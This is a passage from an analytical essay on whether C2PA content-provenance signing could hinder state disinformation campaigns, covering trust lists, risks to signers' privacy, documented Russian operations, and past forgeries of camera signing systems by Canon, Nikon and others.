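With these figures C/V is 0.01, so the state gains if the mark adds more than one percentage point to belief. If a false signature cost $3,000,000, C/V would be 0.6, and the state would lose even if everyone believed its signed fake, because s can't exceed 1. Misplaced confidence is therefore a serious objection if false signatures are cheap, as technical flaws might make them, and a weak one if they are very expensive.

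C2PA gave a high rating on all five scales to "overconfidence in technical signals", meaning that people treat a credential as proof of truth. Gillmor and Stanley (2024), who both work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), add in *Attempts at a Technological Solution to Disinformation Will Do More Harm* that signature schemes have often proved less secure than people think, sometimes because people misinterpret the signatures. The BBC's trial with self-selected users suggests that s does rise.

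In its list of responses to each harm, C2PA (2024) cites design guidance for companies to show people the provenance information and let them judge. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory point out that this guidance is voluntary and that no formal mechanism enforces it.

The reply also works better for some signers than for others. Viewers who see the BBC's name can draw on years of experience with the BBC, but they learn nothing about the photographer from a camera maker's name. They may trust a stranger's picture because they trust the brand.

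### Who gets to look trustworthy

If people distrust unsigned pictures, whoever decides which signatures count also decides whose pictures look suspicious. Gillmor and Stanley fear "a technically-enforced oligopoly on journalistic media". They imagine a newspaper editor who receives a photo signed by a program that a child wrote at home. The editor can't know whether the child signs only authentic pictures or keeps the signing key secret, so Gillmor and Stanley expect editors to trust only big companies such as Adobe, Microsoft and Apple. People who can't afford approved devices, whether in a developing country or a poor American neighbourhood, might then find that nobody believes their videos of official abuse.

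C2PA's assessment supports much of this argument. It gives high ratings on all five scales to two risks: an "implied falsehood" around media without credentials, and a two-tier system in which audiences, platforms and governments dismiss small publishers.

In its guidance on these harms, C2PA also admits that version 2.0 of the standard made signing harder for such publishers. Earlier versions let a program sign on behalf of a person or organisation and did not require signers to be on a trust list. Since version 2.0, a program or device can sign only on its own behalf, and it needs a certificate from a listed authority. C2PA also expects that signing tools won't run in pirated software, which would exclude some people who can't pay for a licence.

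*Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a report by the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, says that as of July 2025 the public knew very little about who managed the trust list or how they tested applicants. The conformance programme has since partly addressed that criticism. The report also describes a practical problem that is harder to dismiss. A researcher who used C2PA on an election observation mission found that files signed with unlisted certificates produced warnings of "unknown" origin, and expected those warnings to confuse people and cause distrust.

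A state broadcaster has the lawyers and money to get through an approval process, but a lone reporter in the same country may have neither. If only the broadcaster is approved, viewers will see a trusted credential on the government's account of the bridge and none on the resident's video.

C2PA replies that its standard is open and that standalone code libraries exist for many kinds of device. It also says people should not dismiss a picture because it has no credential. WITNESS's *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* (2025) gives the same advice and treats provenance as one marker of authenticity alongside fact-checking and forensic analysis.

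This advice conflicts with the hope that signing will expose fakes. AI Frontiers' *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label* predicts that once signing is normal, fabricated material without a credential will "attract more scrutiny". The resident's video would too. In the earlier example of 1,000 recordings, about 66 genuine unsigned recordings lost credibility along with 30 fakes. If everyone followed C2PA's advice, neither group would lose credibility.

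Broadcasters who sign to expose impersonators mostly avoid this conflict, because they give viewers no reason to suspect the resident's video.

### Finding the person behind the camera

In July 2026 WITNESS published *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, a report on a different danger. It contains seven scenarios, and around thirty experts reviewed it, according to WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026). WITNESS still considers provenance systems necessary, and wants safeguards in place before anyone is harmed.

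*How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026), published on Techdirt, quotes one of the scenarios. A documentary filmmaker uses C2PA software because her distributors require it. She enters her name, email address and country when she installs it, and by default the software attaches her account details to every file she exports. She later films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition, and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad. The file still includes her name because the setting to remove it is in an advanced menu she has never opened.

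WITNESS invented the filmmaker, but hidden data in photos has exposed real people. WITNESS's *Harms Modelling in the C2PA* cites the software entrepreneur John McAfee as the most famous precedent.

A credential without a name can still be dangerous, because it can record the time, the GPS position and the device. WITNESS describes a state that collects an activist photographer's credentials from an online store and maps months of movements, even though no single file is sensitive. The World Privacy Forum quotes an election specialist who tested C2PA and warned of "the threat of persecution through metadata". Checking a credential can create a record of who looked at it, so viewers may be exposed too.

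Editing a video can expose it before its owner is ready to release it. Gillmor and Stanley imagine someone who has recorded police brutality and wants to hear the police's account before showing the video, to see whether they lie. If trusted editing happens only on a company's servers, the police may be able to get the video from the company first.

These dangers can prolong disinformation. The government's story about the neighbouring country will last longer if the resident is too frightened to publish the video, or if the police arrive before it is online.

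Even a credential without a name or location contains a certificate, which is itself a trail. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, explains that an authority can always recognise a certificate it issued. A government with power over the authority could therefore ask who received it. Paquin compares four ways of protecting the signer:

| Method | Can viewers link two files to the same signer? | Can the issuer recognise the certificate? | Does the current standard support it? |
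|---|---|---|---|
| Self-made certificate under a pseudonym | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes |
| New certificate for every file | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unlinkable signatures | No | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof added after signing | No | No | Partly |

A self-made certificate suits an anonymous artist who wants to be recognised under one name, but a validator won't report signatures made with it as trusted. Google's Pixel 10 phone uses a new certificate for each picture, so only the issuer can link the pictures to each other.

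The other two methods protect the signer's identity better. With unlinkable signatures, a photographer could prove membership of a news agency without revealing, even to the agency, which member took the picture. A zero-knowledge proof lets a validator confirm that the signature is backed by a certificate from a trusted authority without seeing the certificate's serial number or public key. Paquin has built prototypes of both, but the standard does not support the first, and existing validators can't process the second. For now, a signer who wants a trusted credential has to rely on the issuer to keep their identity secret.

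### When a government makes signing compulsory

C2PA's assessment includes the risk that a country will use the system to force journalists to identify themselves. It rates the severity as high and the likelihood as moderate, and cites the spread of "fake news" laws, some of which already require journalists on social media to register. C2PA's guidance also notes that some governments may issue digital certificates to all their citizens. A law could require people to sign their pictures with those certificates, and the authorities could then use the signatures to persecute journalists.

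WITNESS argues that a law requiring names in Content Credentials would need no change to the standard, because some legitimate uses also require a name. A government could also tell platforms in its own country to accept only signers on a national list, since each checking tool can use its own trust list.

Existing laws do much less than this. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *A Hidden Issue in New AI Laws*, European and Californian rules that began to apply on 2 August 2026 make companies mark the output of their AI generators. The EU's code of practice gives Content Credentials as an example of a suitable mark. Marking an AI image does not require a photographer's name. Masnick predicts that identity requirements are close to inevitable once marking is mandatory. WITNESS thinks the likelier near-term risk is a well-meaning regulator who makes credentials compulsory without understanding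 what information they can expose.

C2PA's broadest reply is that its standard is opt-in and that no C2PA process requires sensitive information. This helps people whose government leaves them the choice, as long as the software offers it clearly. But C2PA can't preserve that choice if a law removes it. It plans to lobby for legislation that avoids misuse and to promote ways of checking that products follow its principles. Lobbying might work in the EU or California, but is unlikely to persuade a government that wants to find its critics.

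Another reply is that C2PA took personal identity out of its core standard in January 2024, when version 2.0 removed assertions about "identified humans". A month later a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), began to develop identity assertions as an optional extension. The removal protects photographers, because a camera that follows only the core standard does not need their names.

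A government that wants names can require the extension. CAWG's *Identity Assertion* describes a "non-repudiable" link between a named person and a file, so the person can't later deny the link. Checking tools that follow CAWG's rules should accept government documents such as driving licences as evidence of identity. The core standard also still allows identity assertions, and according to C2PA it no longer defines how they must express an identity, so a government could supply its own format.

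Pseudonymous signing can still protect a reporter if the law requires only that every picture have a credential. If each file had a new certificate, the police would need the issuer's records to link the reporter's pictures, and an issuer in another country might refuse to hand them over. If the law requires a real name, a pseudonymous credential is illegal, and even Paquin's strongest methods can't help a reporter publish lawfully.

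C2PA's other protection is redaction, which lets someone who signs a new version of a file remove certain assertions, such as the location, from the earlier record. The new manifest must record that a removal took place, and it often shows what kind of information was removed. The list of edits has to stay. The signature also stays, so the certificate can still be used to trace the signer.

C2PA warns that someone may still find details a creator has removed if a watermark leads to a stored copy of an earlier manifest. The feature that lets a broadcaster recover lost credentials could therefore expose the resident. C2PA recommends telling creators about this risk and letting them decide whether to use these stores. A government that made signing compulsory could also make storage compulsory, forbid redaction, or order a store within its reach to hand over the original.

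The resident's simplest protection is to delete the whole manifest before sending the video. Where signing is voluntary, this only makes the video somewhat less credible. Where it is compulsory, local platforms might refuse the file, and the resident would have to get it to a broadcaster abroad, which could check the video and publish it under its own signature without naming the resident.

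## Do state campaigns need signed media?

A government has reason to obtain a false signature only if its fakes would fail without one. The best evidence comes from Russia, whose campaigns Western governments and researchers have documented in unusual detail. Russian operators use copied logos, hired actors and invented newspapers, and some of their stories have reached millions of people without anyone asking for a credential. Whether signing could have hindered these campaigns depends on the kind of fake.

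### False use of a news organisation's name

In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 internet domains used by the Doppelganger campaign. The department alleges that three Russian companies ran the campaign under the direction of the Russian Presidential Administration, in particular Sergei Kiriyenko, its first deputy chief of staff. The companies registered web addresses that resembled those of real news organisations, such as washingtonpost.pm, and presented Russian government messages there as the organisations' own reporting. Influencers, paid advertisements and false social media profiles sent readers to the sites. Investigators obtained internal meeting notes and project proposals, so the attribution is strong. The department gave no readership figures in its announcement.

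Signed news photos would have helped these readers little, because a false article can include a genuine photo with a valid credential. The web address was a better clue, but the operators relied on readers not noticing it.

Signing can help more against fake broadcasts. Operation Overload, which researchers also call Matryoshka or Storm-1679, makes clips that look like reports from real news organisations. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found that about 300 accounts on X, Bluesky and TikTok took part in the second quarter of 2025 (*Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics*, 2025). On X, 70% of the posts impersonated media organisations, most often Euronews, the BBC and Deutsche Welle. ISD calls the operation "Russian-aligned" but does not name an agency behind it. It identified the accounts by signs such as creation dates, stolen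 logos, AI voices and contact with suspected bot networks, which is weaker evidence than the documents in the Doppelganger case.

The operation's output rose from roughly 19 false items a month to more than 70. *Operation Overload*, by the Finnish software company CheckFirst and the organisation Reset Tech, counts nearly 600 items in about eight months from September 2024, which used the identities of more than 180 people and institutions. The researchers had found 230 in the year to June 2024, according to RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. The operation was still active in November 2026, when its operators spread clips posing as Western media during riots in France, according to Mukhina's *Covert Russian network uses France’s riots to paint Macron’s government as weak* (2026).

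Supporters of signing want broadcasters to keep a complete signed record, which would be most useful to fact-checkers here. Overload's operators sent more than 700 emails to journalists, researchers and fact-checkers, often asking them to investigate the operation's own fakes. ISD thinks the aim is to waste their time or to get coverage. If Euronews kept such a record, a fact-checker could dismiss each fake Euronews clip much faster.

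A signed archive would cover only the organisations that keep one. ISD's *Stolen voices* describes how the operators also cloned the voices of experts, and in the first three months of 2025 they used the logos of more than 80 organisations or the voices of people from them. An individual expert, such as a university lecturer, has no signed archive of everything he or she has said.

### Staged scenes

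Storm-1516 would be the hardest campaign to hinder with signing. It typically produces videos in which a supposed witness or whistle-blower accuses a politician of something scandalous. In May 2025 France's security secretariat, the SGDSN, published an analysis by VIGINUM, its agency for detecting foreign digital interference, of 77 of the campaign's operations between August 2023 and early March 2025. Thirty-five attacked Ukraine or its leaders, and fourteen of those accused President Volodymyr Zelensky and his circle of spending Western aid on things like yachts, villas and Adolf Hitler's car. Most of the rest attacked Western politicians and elections.

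France blamed Russia the same day. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) refers to 77 "Russian information campaigns". The agency's analysts were more cautious about who gave the orders. They confirmed that John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who lives in Russia, and organisations close to the Russian government were involved, but called coordination by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, a possibility. The US Treasury had already sanctioned a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, for directing and subsidising deepfakes about candidates in the 2024 US election. *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), from the disinformation research group DFRLab, reports that Microsoft considers Storm-1516 a likely offshoot of the Internet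 Research Agency, the Russian "troll factory". These accounts differ over who is in charge, but all point to Russia.

For more than half of the 77 operations, the operators recruited people to play witnesses, act in scenes or record voice-overs. In September 2023 a woman claimed on video to work at the Cartier shop in New York, where Zelensky's wife had supposedly spent over a million dollars. Fact-checkers identified her as a student who had lived in St Petersburg, where the operators had probably recruited her. One French-speaking man appeared in three operations, filmed twice in Paris and once in Courchevel. In one he interviewed passers-by about a Paris bridge that the city had supposedly renamed after the Red Army.

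If the operators had filmed the Cartier video on a phone that supports C2PA, its manifest would correctly record the phone model and the time of filming, and a validator would report the signer as trusted. The scene would still be false, because the woman did not work at Cartier. The operators would not have to steal a key or tamper with a device, so C, the cost of a false signature in the earlier model, would be little more than the price of the phone.

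A truthful signature could still cause the operators some trouble. If the phone had recorded its location, which the standard doesn't require, the manifest might have placed the "New York" employee in Russia. A timestamp would have shown when someone filmed the scene. The operators do make careless mistakes, and once dated a forged article from the British newspaper *The Independent* later than the day they first posted it.

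The operators could also leave the whistle-blower video unsigned, because a frightened witness has good reason to remove a credential, as the resident who filmed the bridge's rusted cables might. Even people who had learned to distrust unsigned news footage might accept an unsigned video from someone who claimed to be in danger.

The same excuse works for supposed leaks, because nobody expects a secretly recorded call to have a credential from the speakers. In August 2024 a site linked to Dougan published what it called leaked phone calls between Barack Obama and a former adviser about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. VIGINUM thinks the recordings were probably synthetic.

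Deepfakes of private individuals are equally hard to expose by their missing signatures. In October 2024 the operators posted a video in which a man claimed to be a former pupil whom Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice president, had sexually assaulted. The man named in the video had attended the school where Walz taught, and several news organisations concluded that the operators had copied his face. Signing could protect Walz's own broadcasts, but a man who has never published signed videos can't cite a missing signature as evidence that a video of him is fake.

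### Real footage with a false story

Provenance signing deals better with old footage presented as new, because a timestamp can show that the caption is wrong. But anyone who reposts a video can delete its credential, so this mostly catches people who are careless or don't know the footage is old. A state campaign would usually soon learn to delete it. The original credential is more useful to an investigator, who can use it to prove the footage's age after finding the earlier copy. The credential doesn't help when the date is right and only the explanation is false.

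Some fakes change part of a real recording. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation classes real footage with synthetic sound as a "partial fake", according to the Odessa Journal. An altered copy would normally circulate without the original's credential, so people would discover the change only if someone found the original. The BBC's correction of its Haitian cemetery video shows how important finding the original can be.

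On 15 November 2026 a Russian military blogger posted a clip crediting a Russian army corps with an artillery strike in the Ukrainian town of Druzhkivka. Katola (2026), in *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI*, reports that the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, cited the clip as AI-doctored and had already linked the same corps to other suspected AI fakes. A missing credential would count against such a clip only if people expected armies to sign their footage, and an army could meet that expectation by signing in its own name.

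### Text

Much of the Russian output contains no pictures or recordings to check. The CopyCop network consists mostly of invented local newspapers and similar sites, and it uses language models to rewrite real news, often adding a pro-Russian slant. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, counts over 300 new sites in the first nine months of 2025. The company's analysts judge that Dougan very likely runs them with support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise and the GRU. They treat CopyCop and Storm-1516 as the same network, while VIGINUM describes CopyCop as a part of Storm-1516 that other Russian operations also use.

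The operators seem to hold most of the sites in reserve. Of 35 that posed as American news outlets, only six had published the network's own false stories or appeared in social media posts. The other 29 recycled news, and the operators can use these established-looking sites when they want to plant a story.

Signing articles would change little, since CopyCop's papers could sign in their own invented names. Marks added by AI companies don't help either, because a government can avoid generators that label their output. CopyCop appears to run modified versions of Meta's openly available Llama 3 models on its own servers. One of its sites posed as France Télévisions, which already signs its daily news. The broadcaster's signatures protect its videos but can't stop someone from copying its name and design onto a web page.

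A case from December 2026 shows that a state may not need a recording to promote a claim. A user with 18 followers on the publishing site Medium posted a transcript of a phone call in which Emmanuel Macron and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, supposedly agreed to prolong the war in Ukraine until at least 2029. The post, in Japanese and error-strewn English, included no audio and cited no source. Fornusek (2026) reports in *Fact check* that Russian state news agencies and senior officials spread it within two days, that the Kremlin's spokesperson insisted it was genuine, and that the Foreign Ministry summoned the French and British ambassadors. There is no clear evidence yet that a Russian network wrote the post, but Russian officials gave it most of its importance.

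Downing Street replied that it publishes summaries of all the prime minister's calls with world leaders, and that this one never took place. Supporters of signing make the same argument for broadcasters, that an item missing from a complete record is not genuine. The record could persuade a neutral journalist, but it could not stop a government that wanted to use the story.

Signing would also do nothing about the planning behind a campaign. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran have used tools such as ChatGPT and Claude to plan propaganda campaigns, citing people familiar with US intelligence and independent researchers. Two of those people called Russia the most aggressive around the 2026 US midterm elections, with China and Iran also active. Iran has combined influence campaigns with hacking. *Russia, Iran,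 China continue influence campaigns in final weeks before Election Day* (Microsoft, 2024) describes how Iranian hackers broke into the account of a prominent Republican politician. Material from a hacked account can be genuine, and a signature check would then expose nothing. Lessons from Russia's fakes may not apply to those of China and Iran, which are much less well documented.

### Crude fakes and polished ones

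State-level operations also produce low-effort fakes, and a large share of what they publish is cheap and careless. According to the SGDSN report, Storm-1516's amateur actors mostly read out a script, and many of those who spoke French or English had strong Eastern European accents. The owner of one X account admitted receiving $100 to post a video about Haitians voting illegally in the US. Michigan Public (2024) reported that US intelligence and security agencies said Russian actors had "manufactured" the video. A South African news site received about €620 for publishing a story about Kenyan workers moving to Germany.

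The operators put their effort into spreading the material. They chose actors whose language suited each story, and sometimes prepared a false persona's account for weeks before using it. One invented environmental journalist began sharing ecology articles twelve days before he posted his accusation. The operators also placed the story in foreign news outlets, mainly in Africa and the Middle East, in at least half of the operations, so that pro-Russian accounts could cite what looked like independent reporting.

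If polish made the difference, the well-made items should have travelled further than the crude ones. The published figures do not show that pattern:

| Item | How the operators made it | Known reach | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accusation against Walz, 2024 | Probable deepfake of a real former pupil | Over 5 million views on X in less than 24 hours | SGDSN |
| Claim that Ukraine had murdered an Egyptian journalist, 2023 | Testimony from a supposed brother, then articles in Egyptian newspapers | In 35% of posts on X with the word "Zelensky" over 48 hours | SGDSN |
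| Overload posts on Bluesky, 2025 | Fake news clips with stolen logos and AI voices | Less than one like per post on average | ISD |
| CopyCop's rewritten news, 2024 | Text from a language model | Little or no spread on social media | Recorded Future |
| Macron–Burnham transcript, 2026 | Text alone, with obvious errors | Endorsement by the Kremlin's spokesperson | Fornusek |

Storm-1516 spread the staged testimony and the Walz deepfake through its network of websites, influencers and paid accounts, and both reached large audiences. ISD considers Overload sophisticated but found little sign that real people engaged with its posts. Distribution therefore seems to matter more than production quality.

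Platform removals are part of the explanation. ISD found that X had removed 73% of the Overload posts in its sample, and that TikTok and Bluesky had removed over 90%. But VIGINUM found that platforms had suspended few of the dozens of Storm-1516 accounts that journalists had exposed. A scandalous accusation shortly before an election may also interest people more than another fake news bulletin, regardless of production quality. None of these studies compared crude and polished versions of the same story.

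View counts are also weak evidence of belief. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, identified 20 false claims by Storm-1516 in France between January 2025 and February 2026 that drew 194 million views, according to *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation*. One person can account for many views, and some may come from bots. ISD saw TikTok accounts with more likes than views, which suggests automated activity. After the 2024 US election, NPR (2024) reported no indication that Russian, Iranian or Chinese efforts had swayed the result.

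Some stories have still spread beyond their original audience. Members of the US Congress repeated the claim that Zelensky had bought two yachts for $75 million. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that JD Vance, now the US vice president, also repeated one of the network's stories. A politician who wants to argue against aid to Ukraine has a motive to accept a story that helps them do so, and may not look closely at the video.

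Much state disinformation is low-effort, so a defence that stopped only low-effort fakes could still hinder part of it, most obviously Overload's. Its operators produce clips in bulk, each of little value, and depend on the names of broadcasters that could sign their media. By the same figures, though, these fakes already reach few real people, so the gain would be limited. Storm-1516's staged testimony reaches far more, and signing would do almost nothing to expose it.

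### If people did distrust unsigned media

Few people yet treat a missing credential as a warning sign, so Russian operators have had no reason to acquire credentials. Their present habits show that they don't need signed media now, but not what they would do if people began to distrust unsigned pictures. The safest way to judge that is by how they reacted when other defences got in their way.

In early 2024 Western hosting companies blocked several of Dougan's websites. Documents obtained by the *Washington Post* suggest he may have turned to the GRU and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise for help with a new server. After that, VIGINUM's analysts noticed that the network hid its infrastructure better and stopped repeating mistakes that researchers had publicly described. The whistle-blowers in Storm-1516's early videos were actors with hidden faces, but from February 2024 the operators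 could use AI to give them visible faces.

State operators don't change their methods more than they have to. Recorded Future's analysts found only marginal improvements in CopyCop's methods in 2025, and Bond (2026) reports in *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* that Kremlin-backed groups were reviving tactics from earlier elections. This suggests that operators would ignore signing as long as unsigned fakes worked. If those began to fail, recording staged scenes on phones that sign their footage would be a smaller change than several they have already made.

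Putting a broadcaster's signature on a fake would be much harder, but the operators may be able to get help from hackers. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that a GRU officer coordinated Storm-1516's work with that of the hacker group Ember Bear.

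## Can a camera be made to sign a false image?

Whether signing stops a state depends largely on C, the cost of a false signature. One way to get one is to make a camera sign a false image. Outsiders have publicly defeated one signing system from Canon and two from Nikon, and these cases give some idea of C in practice.

### The systems before C2PA

Canon's Original Data Security system attached verification data to every photo from a supported camera so that Canon's checking kit could detect whether the file had been altered. Canon intended the system for photos used as evidence, but news agencies such as the Associated Press used it too. According to IPA's *EOS Original Data Security System*, a record from Japan's IT security certification body, the version for a professional camera passed its evaluation in August 2007 at the second-lowest of seven assurance grades in the Common Criteria,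 an international standard for testing security products.

In November 2010 ElcomSoft, a Moscow company that makes forensic software, announced that it had extracted the signing key from a Canon camera. ElcomSoft's *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (2010) reports that the company used the key to sign altered pictures, which Canon's own verification kit accepted as originals. ElcomSoft informed Canon and the CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of security flaws, and withheld the technical details.

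ElcomSoft stood to gain from the publicity, but Canon confirmed the substance of its claim. In a notice to customers, *Alteration of image originality verification data*, Canon admits that retouched images "could be incorrectly verified as authentic". The notice lists three affected kits but offers no repair. IPA revoked its certificate in July 2011, seven months after ElcomSoft's announcement.

By then Nikon had the same problem. In April 2011 ElcomSoft (2011) reported that it had extracted a signing key from a Nikon camera and made forgeries that passed Nikon's checking software. The flaw affected every current Nikon model that supported the system. ElcomSoft had contacted most of Nikon's branches and received no meaningful response. In July Nikon's US branch posted an advisory that confirmed only that other websites had published reports of a vulnerability (reproduced in The Digital Picture's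 *Nikon Posts Image Authentication Software Service Advisory*, 2011).

In both cases, ElcomSoft found the secret key inside the camera, so it did not have to break the mathematics of digital signatures. Anyone with a copied key can sign any number of pictures, including computer-generated ones, without using the camera again, which makes the model's n very large. Neither maker's notice mentions cancelling a key.

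Vladimir Katalov, ElcomSoft's chief executive, asked how anyone could know that others had not been making undetectable forgeries for years. He offered no evidence that they had. But the public record contains only the flaws that their finders announced, and an intelligence service would have strong reasons to keep any flaw it found secret.

### The Nikon Z6 III

Nikon tried again on 27 August 2025, when a firmware update added C2PA signing to its Z6 III. Nikon aimed the new Nikon Authenticity Service mainly at media organisations and at creators who need their work to be trusted.

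Adam Horshack, a photographer who owned two Z6 IIIs, tested the feature. On 4 September the photography site PetaPixel reported that his camera with a certificate had signed a picture that came mostly from his other camera, which had no certificate. Nikon later said it had confirmed the fault on the same date.

On 5 September Nikon suspended the service. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* notes that the company did not say what was wrong. Nikon stopped issuing new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until it next connected to Nikon's cloud service.

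Over the following weeks, Horshack got his Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon then emailed registered users to say that it was invalidating every certificate it had issued since the launch, and that their existing credentials were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reports that the forged pictures still passed in verification tools that did not check for revocation. Nikon also switched off its own online verification for all its cameras, according to *Photo news*, a column on the German technology site heise.

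In the email quoted in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, Nikon promised an announcement when the service resumed. Nikon had not restored it by 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). The service had run for nine days and then been off for almost a year.

The signature on Horshack's pug picture was valid, the hash matched and the certificate was genuine, but the signed statement that the camera had taken the picture was false. Horshack did not break the cryptography or need to see the signing key, so locking the key more securely inside the camera would not have stopped him.

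Nikon responded far better than it had in 2011. It suspended the service a day after the first press report, and Horshack told PetaPixel that he thought Nikon had done everything it possibly could. But the remedy also stripped early adopters' genuine photos of their credentials, because the fault had been in the firmware since the service began and no cut-off date could have separated the good signatures from the bad.

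heise thinks the actual damage was probably minor, because few people use Content Credentials yet. Its columnist would like the companies behind the standard to test one another's new firmware before release, even if that delays products. Shared testing might well have caught this fault, since one customer found it within days. That customer also went public. An intelligence service that made the same discovery could have kept it and signed false pictures until someone else noticed.

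### Genuine photos of false scenes

Even a camera with no faults will sign a photo of a film set or a screen, and the C2PA standard does not guarantee otherwise. Photographing a screen is the more worrying loophole for faking events that nobody could stage, such as a bridge collapse, because a screen can show anything. Sony's cameras can check that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image on a display. Apple has not said whether Reference Image has a similar check. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026), Sam Gregory of WITNESS, whom Apple briefed before the launch, raises this question and notes that specialist photo-verification apps have looked for pictures of screens for some time.

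The column in heise argues that photographing a monitor would not be enough to make a fake believable. Few people would believe a photo of the US president that an unknown person in a small town had taken from a screen, but they might believe one that a well-known agency photographer had signed outside the White House. This is true when viewers can see who took the picture and where. But C2PA's core standard leaves out the photographer's identity and makes location optional. The stories in Storm-1516's videos also come from supposed private witnesses, so nobody would expect an agency photographer to have been there.

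Recording data from other sensors, as the LessWrong essayist proposes, would make a photo of a screen harder to pass off, and Sony's three-dimensional check is a step in that direction. The extra data would do little against actors. If an actor sits in a room and says she works at Cartier, the depth, sound and motion readings will all agree, because she is sitting there talking. Sony's service also doesn't cover video.

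Recording more sensor data also has drawbacks for honest people. Gregory credits Apple's Reference Image with not relying on location data, which can be inaccurate and can compromise the photographer's privacy. The resident who filmed the rusted cables might be safer if the camera recorded less, even though the footage would then be weaker evidence.

Some events are expensive to stage, though. An intelligence service can hire a witness for very little, but it can't cheaply make a bridge collapse. To get a signed photo of a collapse that never happened, it would need a convincing model, a screen that the camera failed to recognise, or a technical flaw in the camera. Better cameras could make the last two methods much more expensive.

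### Protected hardware

In the Microsoft report, Young and colleagues found that checking tools can't reach high-confidence results when a conventional offline device, such as an ordinary camera, adds the record. Their reason is that the owners of most such devices, other than phones, can replace or alter any program on them, including the one that assembles the manifest. Existing hardware can usually stop someone from copying a key out of the device, but does much less to stop an unauthorised program from using the key on the device.

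The owner of a camera may want to deceive, whereas the administrators of a data centre want its signing service to work properly. Microsoft runs such data centres, so it has an interest in this comparison, but the comparison fits the Z6 III well.

Young and colleagues do not think cloud signing can replace signing on the device. Some photographers have no reliable internet connection, and using an online service is undesirable in some dangerous situations. They propose a secure enclave, a walled-off part of a chip that runs its own software and that the device's owner can't alter. The enclave would hold the key and build the manifest. Everything sent to the enclave would also need protection, because it would sign any false picture it received.

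They consider the problem "relatively tractable" on phones. Android and iOS can detect whether someone has removed the system's built-in restrictions, shield a program from the phone's owner, and provide cryptographic evidence that the expected software is running unmodified. Their example is Google's work on its Pixel phones, and they list the Pixel 10 among the recent devices that support C2PA. Personal computers are much harder to secure. Expensive cameras for news photographers may have protected chips that cheap ones lack.

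Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard introduced a security level on signing certificates to address these differences. A checking tool could treat a photo from a poorly protected camera with more caution than one from a well-protected phone.

This helps only if viewers can see the level and understand it. In January 2026 C2PA had no guidance on how tools should display the levels. Young and colleagues expected platforms to make different choices, some showing the level and others hiding weakly protected manifests, and thought the inconsistency would confuse people. The levels also cover only products in the conformance programme, which as of mid-2026 included no dedicated cameras.

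A grade also can't reflect a flaw that nobody has found. Canon's system had a security certificate when ElcomSoft broke it. If the Z6 III had combined the best-protected chip available with the same firmware flaw, a high grade would have made the pug picture look more credible.

Apple's design goes furthest in protecting the picture itself. Apple (2026) criticises earlier systems for signing a photo only after the phone has processed it, because a picture altered before then still receives a valid signature. In Reference Image, the sensor signs the raw picture data immediately, in a mode that prevents its own software from changing the data. Each sensor generates its own key in the factory and never releases the private half.

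If the photographer wants a viewable picture, the phone sends the raw data to Apple's servers, which check the sensor's signature, carry out the minimum processing and sign the result. Apple says outside experts can examine the software that does this.

Apple's design also proves the earliest time a photo could have been taken, whereas C2PA relies on the camera's own clock for this. An iPhone 18 Pro collects signed time tokens from Apple, every 15 minutes on average, and requests another after it takes a picture. Apple guarantees that the phone took the picture between the times of the last token before it and the first one after. That interval would be longer if the phone were offline, but a government couldn't easily use this to pass off a new picture as an old one.

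If the protection fails, Apple can revoke a single photo or every photo from one sensor, according to passages quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026). Nikon had to cancel everyone's certificates, but Apple could in principle remove one bad device without affecting other photographers. Apple also runs an AI model that looks for raw data its sensors should not physically produce. Gregory explains that Apple keeps the workings of this model private and defends the secrecy, since publishing them would help attackers. As a result, outsiders have to trust Apple's judgement about which pictures are suspicious. InfoQ reports a related complaint from developers that the photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

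These are the manufacturer's claims about a design it published in September 2026, so outsiders have had little time to test them. ElcomSoft announced its attack on Canon's system more than three years after the system was certified.

### The price of a false signature

The model treated C as a single number, but a state would choose the cheapest way to get a signature. If the options are to exploit a flaw in a device, copy a key, present a false scene to the camera, or find a willing signer, then

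C = min(C_flaw, C_key, C_scene, C_signer)

Better chips raise the first two amounts. Checks that detect when a camera is photographing a flat screen raise the third for pictures that nobody can stage. Neither measure affects the price of a willing signer.

The public cases suggest that C is low for weak devices. Horshack had two cameras and spent some weeks on the problem. I will assume the cameras and his time were worth $10,000, which is another invented number. In the model's first case, where the public hardly cared about credentials, a signature was worth $25,000 to the state, so such a flaw would be worth finding even before most people had learned to look for credentials.

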